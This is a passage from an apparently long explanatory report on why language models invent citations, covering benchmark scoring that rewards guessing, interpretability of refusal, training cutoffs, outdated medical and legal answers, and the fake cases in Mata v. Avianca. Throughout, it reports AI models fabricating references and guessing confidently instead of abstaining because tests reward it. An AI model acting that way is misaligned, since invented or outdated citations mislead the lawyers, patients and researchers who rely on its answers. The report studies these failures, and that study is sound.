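The number of facts seen once is therefore mainly an estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. Facts seen once are also hard to learn, because a single mention leaves only a weak trace in a real model's parameters. Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not cover questions or abstentions. The newer proof covers both, and shows that adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text would not solve the problem.

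References to published work fit this account less well than birthdays do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper later published in *Nature*, points out that publications should have a low singleton rate, because a paper turns up on its author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Models nevertheless often invent references. This does not contradict the formula, which only sets a minimum error rate, but something else must be adding errors. The researchers suspect that a neural network is a worse store of titles than a database. They compare this with counting letters, which models can get wrong because they process text as tokens rather than single letters.

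### How often a paper must be cited before a model recalls it

If repetition fixes a reference in a model's parameters, the model should get famous papers right more often than obscure ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a training cutoff of June 2024, and measured repetition by a paper's citation count on Google Scholar. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

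Among the papers that existed, references to more frequently cited papers tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity to the true record was 0.75. According to Niimi, the shift from invention to recall starts at about 90 citations, and recall is nearly word for word at about 1,250.

Both numbers are rough. The first is the midpoint of a curve fitted to about 80 references, and the second is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references. The model can still make errors on papers above the higher number. For example, it gave the wrong year, journal, pages and last author for a paper on retrieval that had 12,218 citations. The model also chose which papers to name and presumably favoured those it could recall, so it might do worse if someone asked it for the full reference to a particular paper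 with 90 citations.

Some parts of a reference need far more repetition than others before a model gets them right. Accuracy for the title and first author improved steadily from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a title and first author in many kinds of text but seldom give page numbers outside a reference list. A reader who recognises the first author and finds that the title exists has therefore checked the parts most likely to be right.

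The year showed no relation to the citation count. Niimi thinks the model picks a year when the topic was being actively researched, rather than recalling the year of the particular paper. The wording of the request may also have mattered. The request was for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023, and all four faulty references that Niimi compares with the true records have that year.

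Fame can also cause errors, because a model with plenty of material about two real papers can combine them into a third that does not exist. Ian Goodfellow is first author of "Generative adversarial nets" (2014) and "Generative adversarial networks" (2020), the second of which had 19,612 citations. GPT-4.1 combined the papers' author list with a title that neither has, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives".

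### Tests that reward guessing

After the first stage, developers train models further, partly to make them decline when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20 per cent chance of getting a citation right can therefore expect 0.2 points if it guesses, but gets 0 if it answers "I don't know". Even a guess with one chance in 60,000 of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

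A penalty for wrong answers can make declining the better choice. The researchers propose choosing a confidence threshold t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 text misprints it as 2). A guess at the citation with a 20 per cent chance of being right now scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should decline. At 75 per cent confidence, guessing and declining score the same on average, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Some school exams have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

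Few of the benchmarks that developers care about give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found that nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so saying "I don't know" may score lower than inventing an answer.

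OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 per cent. o4-mini ranks higher if only correct answers count, but for every 100 questions it gave 51 more answers than the newer model, of which 2 were additional correct answers and 49 were additional errors.

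Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for *Nature*, with somewhat different figures. They also tested both models after telling them that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. After this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5 per cent of the questions, down from 63 per cent. Its correct answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong.

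In February 2026 the researchers also tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, independently, then judged whether the two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. The table shows percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | No answer with safeguard |
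|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed at least a third of the errors in every model, and more than two thirds in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. It also lowered every model's share of correct answers, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would leave it out. If each wrong answer loses one point, all four models score better with the safeguard.

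Newer models still face this trade-off, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's mixed results showed. Anthropic has begun to report a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Guessing raises this score on average whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong, but a citation in a court filing needs to be more reliable than that.

The scoring argument shows that the usual tests favour models that guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from the tests. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but influence which data, methods and versions developers choose. No one in these experiments trained a model under the proposed scoring to see whether it would invent less. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it got fewer questions right than o4-mini, so a developer can accept a slightly lower score.

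### A familiar name can switch off the refusal

The scoring argument treats a model as if it had a known chance of being right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrives at an answer or a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a more readable copy of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then tested their findings by turning features up or down in the original model.

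The researchers first gave the model an unfamiliar name. When it had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", which is a reasonable prediction because the name of a sport usually follows such words. When a user asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied with an apology that it could not find a definitive record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The user-assistant conversation format is enough to activate these features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which are also active by default when a name appears, strengthen them further. When the model is asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model replies "Basketball".

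When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The features therefore affect whether the model answers.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline for Karpathy too.

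The model recognized the researcher's name, but the question was about their publications. Recognizing the name seems to have been enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then produced the most plausible title it could. Niimi's results make this more of a problem, because a researcher's name appears in many more places than the exact details of their papers. The people and subjects that users ask about most are also likely to be familiar to the model. A similar mechanism may have affected the answers to Schwartz's prompts, which mentioned the Montreal Convention, airlines and bankruptcy, all common in ordinary text. That is a guess, since he used a different company's model and no one traced its features.

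The study's method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The readable copy of the model imitates the original imperfectly. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change an answer, and in one failed test, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the explanation. The mechanism exists in one small model, but it is still unknown whether it explains most invented citations in that model or any other.

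### Asking the model whether a source is real

A reader who doubts a citation may ask the model about it, as Schwartz did with *Varghese*. Without retrieval, the reply comes from the same parameters that produced the citation, so it does not verify the citation. If those parameters contain no information about the decision, asking again cannot add any. If they gave a false citation a high probability, a judgement based on the same probabilities will tend to accept it. Kalai and colleagues use this link between generating and judging in their proof.

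By the time the reader asks, the input also contains the citation, and often several sentences that treat it as real. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) measured how a citation in the input affects a model's judgement. They attached real or made-up citations to about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and gave them to seven models. Averaged over true and false claims, real and made-up citations each raised every model's error rate.

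The worst combination was a true claim with a made-up citation. GPT 5.4 mini got 18 per cent of true claims wrong when they stood alone and 37 per cent when they came with a made-up source. On false claims, a made-up source lowered the error rate of three models and raised that of three others, so the models did not simply believe whatever had a citation. The legal claims were also less affected than the rest. Khurana and colleagues never asked whether a citation was real, so their evidence on that question is indirect. It does show that models judge claims less reliably when they come with a citation.

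Asking the original question again in a new conversation is a better way to check an answer with the same model, because invented details tend to vary between attempts, while memorised ones tend to repeat. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which showed that it was guessing. The safeguard in the *Nature* study relied on the same effect.

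Agreement does not prove an answer right, since about 13 per cent of the answers that passed the safeguard were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25 per cent for GPT-5 and 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A plain "yes, it is real" is probably weaker evidence than two matching answers, because the model does not have to reproduce any detail. Suppose a model answers yes for 90 per cent of real citations and 80 per cent of invented ones. A yes should then raise a reader's estimate that a citation is real from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

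A model with web search can do better if it finds the decision and links to it, because the reader can then check the document instead of relying on the model. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Whether a model can always abstain

OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses only a database of fixed questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Many researchers and journalists have concluded that hallucination is inevitable, and the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* seems to support this view.

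The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The 2023 theorem applies to models that are calibrated in the way that the first stage of training encourages. Later training can break this calibration, which has to happen for a model to decline instead of guessing. The theorem also uses a different definition of hallucination from the everyday one. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theorem's framework has no notion of truth apart from the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it has any chance of producing a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The theorem therefore does not prove that a chatbot must give a lawyer invented cases.

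The reply has a weakness, since the database with a calculator cannot answer most of what people ask. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues discuss, shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. The safeguard in the *Nature* study involved a similar trade-off, reducing GPT-5's errors by 30 percentage points and its correct answers by 7.

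How well a model can tell when to abstain is still disputed. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than knowing the answer, because a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori. But a model with some Māori, OpenAI adds, has to judge how far to trust its knowledge, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was in that position when it was asked about Karpathy. GPT-5-mini's results are encouraging, because most of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. But Kalai and colleagues told the four larger models that declining would earn 75 per cent of the credit for a right answer, so a guess was worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence. Without the safeguard, all four scored less than they would have by declining every question.

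## Questions about what happened after the cutoff

In experiments, models get recent sources wrong more often than old ones, but they also get a great many old ones wrong. This suggests that the training cutoff is not the main cause of invented citations, since it would mostly cause errors on recent sources.

### Recent papers and classic papers

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. One request was for the most important and influential ("seminal") papers on a topic, and the other was for significant recent advances from 2020 to 2025. A program then looked for the cited papers in three databases of scholarly publications. When the request was for recent work, 74.1 per cent of the citations failed this check, compared with 55.0 per cent for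 seminal work. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

Both figures are higher than the overall failure rate in the same paper, which is 42 per cent (29,028 of 69,557 citations). The overall rates for individual models run from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Since both figures are above the overall rate, the total must include citations that neither figure covers. These probably come from a part of the experiment in which the models picked the five most relevant papers from a list of real ones. If all of those picks passed, and the two kinds of request produced equally many citations, then about 45,000 citations came from memory and 25,000 from the lists. The overall rates therefore make the models look more reliable than they are when they cite from memory alone.

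Some failed citations also refer to real papers. The program scored each citation from 0 to 100 by how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record, and Naser counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58 per cent of the failures scored between 65 and 79, and a model with web search classified 71 of 75 citations from that range as real papers. Counting the whole range as real would cut the overall failure rate from 42 to 17 per cent. The 74.1 per cent is therefore the share of citations that did not closely match a real paper, and the share that were invented must be lower.

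Even if the cutoff explained the entire gap between recent and seminal papers, it would account for only 19 of the 74 points. It probably accounts for less, because much of the period from 2020 to 2025 came before these models' cutoffs. For example, OpenAI gives a cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o-mini, and Meta gives August 2024 for Llama 4 Scout. Both models' training data could have included a paper from 2022, but other writers had had little time to cite it. Naser accepts both explanations, that recent papers may fall after the cutoff or may appear in too few documents.

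Other results in the study support thin coverage as the explanation. Subject made more difference than the age of the papers. The failure rate was 27 per cent in AI and 50 per cent in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals. The dates on the failed citations were 10.5 years old on average, only about a year newer than those on the confirmed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than Claude Haiku 3.5, at 57 per cent compared with 49, although its training text ran to a later date.

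Most of the ten models were small and inexpensive, and Naser left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Agreement between models was a useful sign that a paper exists. Titles that only one model produced matched a real paper 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for titles from two models and 95.6 per cent for titles from three or more. Invented details vary from model to model, much as they vary when one model answers the same question twice. These match rates may be too favourable if they include papers that several models picked from the same list. Two models from one company are also not independent. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54 per cent of their combined titles in common, while most pairs of models shared 15 to 25 per cent.

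### Finding the date from a model's answers

Developers state a single cutoff date for everything a model learned. Pęzik and colleagues instead estimate the date from the questions a model can answer. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have worked out beforehand. A suitable question would be "On what date did Disney announce Bob Iger's return as chief executive?" If a model keeps answering such questions correctly from one week of news to the next, it must have trained on text written after those events.

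The researchers told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not have the answer, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 2. They then sorted the scores by date and ran an algorithm to find abrupt drops in the average. Each drop the algorithm adds carries a penalty, so a few lucky guesses or unusually hard questions should not produce a drop. The table shows the results for six models.

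| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Drops found | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
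| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for the next 22 months, and then to 0.05. Anthropic's stated cutoff fits the second drop well, but someone who relied on it would not know that the model declined almost half the questions about 2023 and 2024. Pęzik and colleagues call the dates of such drops partial cutoffs. They suggest that a model may get most of its knowledge in a first round of training and then train on a smaller amount of newer text in later rounds.

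Their results may have another explanation. At least eleven models from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, have their first drop in the second half of February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a round of training in the same fortnight. They may all have used the same collection of web pages, or the questions may become harder at that point.

A model's effective cutoff on a particular subject is the date up to which it answers reliably about that subject, and it can be earlier than the stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks a model for tax advice. The model's advertised cutoff is 2023, but its knowledge of the tax code effectively ends in 2022. To find effective cutoffs, the researchers took dated versions of the same material, such as Wikipedia articles, and measured which version a model predicted best. For many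 models, that version was far older than the stated cutoff suggested. One reason is that web pages collected in one year contain a lot of text from earlier years. Another is that the filters developers use to remove duplicates can leave many near-identical old copies in place.

The last column of the table shows how differently models respond to questions about events after their cutoffs. GPT-4o declined nearly all of them. GPT-OSS-120B, which gives its own cutoff as September 2021, declined only a third of the questions about events after September 2023. Its average score on those questions was 0.19 out of 2, so it was mostly making up answers about events at least two years after its stated cutoff. A model that can state its cutoff does not necessarily use it to decide when to decline.

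A refusal does not prove that the knowledge is missing either, because developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onwards, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. The paper also warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

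### Knowing about a change and giving the old answer

A model can also learn about a change and still answer as if it had not happened. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units (called wards here) with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen (2026) used this reform in *ViAdminShift* to test 67 models, many of them released in 2026. Bình Dương province, for example, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City, so the correct answer for every ward in it changed on a known day.

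Phan and Nguyen first checked which models had learned about the reform. They asked for the current province of 80 wards, beginning each question with "after the 2025 reorganization". Twenty models passed by naming only the new province for at least half of the wards. The researchers then asked these models the same questions without the opening words, as an ordinary user would. Fourteen of them now gave only the new province in at most 11 per cent of their answers. Some of their other answers mentioned both provinces, but GPT-5.5 gave only the old one every time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were among the best, giving only the new province about half the time.

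Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question restored much of the knowledge, although these words do not mention any reform. Six models then answered every question correctly. Weaker models improved less, and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered only 20 per cent correctly.

The date also worked better inside the question than in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Many chat services put today's date in the system prompt, but when Phan and Nguyen tried this with 12 models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, ten still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of cases. When the models reasoned first and the question began with "as of", seven out of eight never gave the old province alone. The researchers also offered six models a tool for looking up the date without telling them to use it, and five never used it.

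Mentioning a date can make a model overcorrect. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign some wards in unaffected provinces to a neighbouring province, as if the date meant that something must have changed.

A question that names an abolished district could reasonably be about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names, without the districts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of their answers, so the old wording had probably led them to give the old province. But when a ward's new name had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82 per cent of the time. The results come from one reform in one language, and most rest on a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

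The study did not examine the models' training text, but Phan and Nguyen think the models may answer from the old map because so much more text describes it. If so, a model whose cutoff falls after a change may still give an outdated answer, and a test made up only of plain questions will miss some of what the model has learned.

### Medical guidelines: a missing update or a weaker model?

In medicine, the simplest effect of a cutoff is that the answer omits newer information. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* compared doctors' replies on COVID-19 treatment with ChatGPT's. The doctors mentioned Paxlovid, an antiviral drug available since December 2021. ChatGPT did not, possibly because its training text ended in September 2021. A patient relying on ChatGPT's reply would not know to check for the drug.

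*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested for this effect on a larger scale, using 363 multiple-choice questions about changes to an American COVID-19 treatment guideline between its August 2021 and June 2023 versions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, whose cutoffs fall after the second version, all scored above 90 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, which have earlier cutoffs, scored 76 and 35 per cent. The researchers concluded that the improvement came from newer training text and not just from the size of the models.

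The comparison cannot support so firm a conclusion, because the models with early cutoffs were also older and weaker. Every question concerned advice that had changed, so the scores do not show whether the old models would have done as badly on advice that had stayed the same. The two old models differed by 41 points, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer models, though neither had a cutoff late enough to cover the new guideline. GPT-3.5 Turbo got three quarters of the questions right with a cutoff almost two years before the guideline came out, which suggests that general medical knowledge and having answers to choose from helped it a good deal.

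A more informative test keeps the model the same and changes the text it is given. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports such a test of GPT-4, run a few days after the World Health Organization updated its hepatitis B guidelines in 2024. The researchers wrote five patient cases for which the old and new guidelines recommended different treatment. Seven physicians judged that GPT-4's recommendations agreed with the new guidelines 51 per cent of the time without the new text and 91 per cent of the time with it. Five cases are very few, but a difference in model strength cannot explain this result, since the same model could apply the new advice once it had the text.

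In a broader test, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 721 questions based on real changes in medical guidelines. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy declined gradually as the current guidelines got newer, in a roughly straight line that continued past each model's cutoff with no sudden fall. The researchers suspect that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because other publications have had less time to cite them.

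This seems to conflict with the abrupt drops that Pęzik and colleagues found, but the two tests require different kinds of answers. A model that has never seen a new guideline can still pick the right treatment from a short list, but nobody can work out the date of an unexpected death. Together the results suggest that the cutoff matters most for exact, unpredictable details, such as the volume and page of a court decision.

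Search does not always solve the problem. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 80 to 85 per cent, and the other lowered it to 77. In a failure they examined closely, the model had retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have contradicted it. Phan and Nguyen found a similar problem when they gave small models an old and a new passage about the same place. Models that had not learned about the reform gave the outdated answer in 14 to 30 per cent of cases, and adding a date to each passage barely helped. In the hepatitis study, by contrast, GPT-4 had received the current guidelines and did not have to choose between versions.

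### Overturned decisions in court

In law, the equivalent of an old guideline is a decision that a higher or later court has overturned. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of court cases involving false material from AI. Pfefferkorn explains in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the database has a separate category for decisions that were no longer good law. This category is small. In a version of the database with 979 cases, the fifty most recent entries all date from January 2026, and 47 of them involve invented decisions while only two involve overturned ones.

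One of the two is *Tolbert v. State*, from the Georgia Court of Appeals. The lawyer's filing cited an overturned decision, misrepresented another decision and contained three false quotations. The court referred the lawyer to the state bar, required further legal training and ordered the lawyer to send the court's opinion to the client. In the other, *Riverchase v. Goldwyn* in Kansas, a person without a lawyer cited an overturned decision and three invented ones and received a warning.

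Neither entry proves that a training cutoff was to blame. In both cases the court only implied that AI had been used, and the entries do not say when the cited decision lost its force. If that happened in the 1990s, it was well within the period covered by any current model's training text. Lawyers also cited overturned decisions long before chatbots existed. The database therefore probably misses many such errors, because a judge has good reason to suspect AI when a decision cannot be found at all, but may attribute the citation of an overturned one to ordinary carelessness.

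A change in American law shows how the cutoff could cause such an error. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, 467 U.S. 837 (1984), the Supreme Court held that judges should accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled it on 28 June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023. A lawyer in 2025 might ask the model, without search, for authority that a court should defer to an agency. *Chevron* is the obvious answer, and the model is likely to get the volume and page right because judges cited the decision for forty years.

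To find the error, the lawyer would have to check how later courts treated *Chevron*, for example in the notices that commercial legal databases attach to decisions. Reading *Chevron* itself would not reveal the error, because the model's description of the decision is accurate.

A model with a cutoff after June 2024 could have learned about the overruling and might still recommend *Chevron*, if models treat law as they treated Vietnam's provinces. The Vietnamese study did not test this. A lawyer can reduce the risk by asking whether the decision is still good law as of today's date, but that answer also comes from the model and needs the same check.

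### Why the cutoff does not explain Mata

The six invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* carried dates from 1999 to 2019. Schwartz used ChatGPT in early 2023, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Pęzik and colleagues list September 2021 as the cutoff OpenAI gives for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most recent invented decision was dated about two years before that cutoff, so all six could have been in the training text if they had existed.

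The real law also predates the model's cutoff. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation*, decided in 2014, a federal court rejected the argument that Schwartz wanted to make. To mention this obscure trial-court ruling, the model needed either a strong enough trace of it from training or a search that would find it. Schwartz had also asked only for decisions on his client's side.

The effective cutoff could partly explain the invented decisions, since a model's knowledge of court decisions may lag behind its knowledge of news. A lag of two or three years could make decisions from 2019 unusually hard to recall. But it is unlikely to explain why the model made up decisions from 1999 and 2012 just as readily.

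A later cutoff would not have supplied the missing cases either, because no court ever decided them. It might help a lawyer who asks about *Varghese* today, because a great deal of text since June 2023 has described that decision as fake, and a newer model may have learned this. The model would not have the same advantage with a false case that nobody has written about.

The two explanations lead to different precautions. A lawyer who blames the cutoff may conclude that it is safe to ask a chatbot for older decisions and look up only the recent ones. That rule would not have caught any of the six invented decisions in *Mata*.

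### What a notice about the cutoff tells the reader

Chatbots often mention the cutoff themselves. When researchers asked the September 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 for references on kidney disease, it replied, "I cannot provide specific references or cite recent studies". According to *AI-Driven Patient Education in Chronic Kidney Disease*, it explained that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no direct access to outside databases. The cutoff explains why it could not cite a study from 2022, but only the lack of database access explains why its references to older studies would also be unreliable. A reader who remembers only the cutoff date may therefore doubt citations to recent studies and still trust the older ones.

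Developers also give the model this information without showing it to the user. Before each conversation, the software around Muse-Glimmer-30B, a Meta model, adds a block of text that states the model's cutoff and the current date. With this block in place, the model answered plain questions with only the new Vietnamese province for 55 per cent of wards, compared with 9 per cent when Phan and Nguyen removed it. A user would not have known that the block was there or that it improved the answers.

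The medical research on cutoffs does little to settle the separate question of whether a visible notice makes people trust an answer less. A newer version of the COVID-19 study is titled *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), but the results in its abstract are all model scores. Its remark that users may place too much trust in fluent but outdated advice is conjecture.

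A notice may help with recent events but do little for older sources. Someone who reads that a model's knowledge ends in September 2021 has good reason to doubt what it says about 2022, but may also assume that the model's knowledge covers everything earlier. The notice could even increase trust in a decision dated 2019, such as *Varghese*. An experiment could test this by showing people the same real and invented citations with and without the notice, and asking how sure they are that each source exists.

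## Tests of chatbots and legal research tools on case law

Two Stanford-led studies measured how often AI tools get case law wrong, which *Mata v. Avianca* cannot show because it involves one lawyer's use of one chatbot. The first study tested chatbots that answered without searching for sources, and the second tested commercial tools that search a legal database before answering. Developers have since replaced the models and tools in both studies, so the error rates are out of date, but lawyers still encounter the same kinds of error.

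### Questions about 15,000 real decisions

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which could search. The researchers asked the models more than 800,000 questions, of up to 14 kinds, about three random samples of 5,000 decisions, one each from the US Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal trial courts.

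For nine kinds of question, the researchers could compare the answer with a record in a legal dataset. No dataset held the answers to the other five kinds, such as questions about a decision's central holding (the legal rule it establishes). For these, they asked the same question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counted an error if the answers contradicted each other, since at least one had to be false. This method gives only a minimum number of errors because it misses cases where both answers are false but agree.

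GPT-4 got 58 per cent of the checkable questions wrong and Llama 2 got 88 per cent wrong, with the other two models in between. The table shows GPT-4's error rates on some of the questions.

| Question about a real decision | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
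| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | Not asked |
| Name a decision that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its central holding? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

The 58 per cent includes false statements about real decisions, such as naming the wrong judge, so it is not a rate of invented citations. The figure also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-4 always identified the Supreme Court because the question included the citation, and the *U.S. Reports* prints only that court's decisions, whereas the series for trial courts covers 94 of them. On whether a court had affirmed or reversed the ruling below, GPT-4 did little or no better than a coin toss.

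The citation row is odd, because obscure trial-court rulings should be the hardest to cite. Refusals probably explain it, since Dahl and colleagues did not count them as errors. Requests for quotations had a similar result. When the researchers simply asked for a quotation from an appeals decision, the error rate was 0.1 per cent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-3.5. When they put a few sample questions and answers before the request, the rates rose to 64 and 100 per cent. Neither model can have memorised nearly every appeals decision, so both must have declined most of the plain requests. The samples seem to have made them guess instead.

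Dahl and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 whether each case in their sample was real, as Schwartz had asked a GPT-3.5 model about *Varghese*. All the cases were real, and GPT-3.5 wrongly denied fewer than one in 200 when it saw no sample answers. The researchers attributed this low error rate partly to a tendency to answer yes about any case, which showed when they asked about fake ones.

### Prominence, place and year

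On the checkable questions, the models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court decisions and the most about trial court decisions. Among the appeals courts, they did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbours, and on three circuits in the north-east. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers usually regard it as the most influential appeals court.

The researchers measured the prominence of Supreme Court decisions by their position in the network of citations between cases. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply only for decisions above the 90th percentile of prominence.

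Errors were most common on the oldest and newest Supreme Court decisions and least common on those from 1953 to 1969. The newest decisions in the sample date from 2015, about six years before GPT-3.5's training cutoff, so the cutoff cannot explain that model's errors on them. A more likely cause is that the training data contained little about them, as with recent scientific papers and medical guidelines.

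Most lawsuits begin and end in a trial court and depend on little-known decisions. Dahl and colleagues concluded that the risks were highest for people without a lawyer, who might benefit most from free legal information.

### False premises and repeated answers

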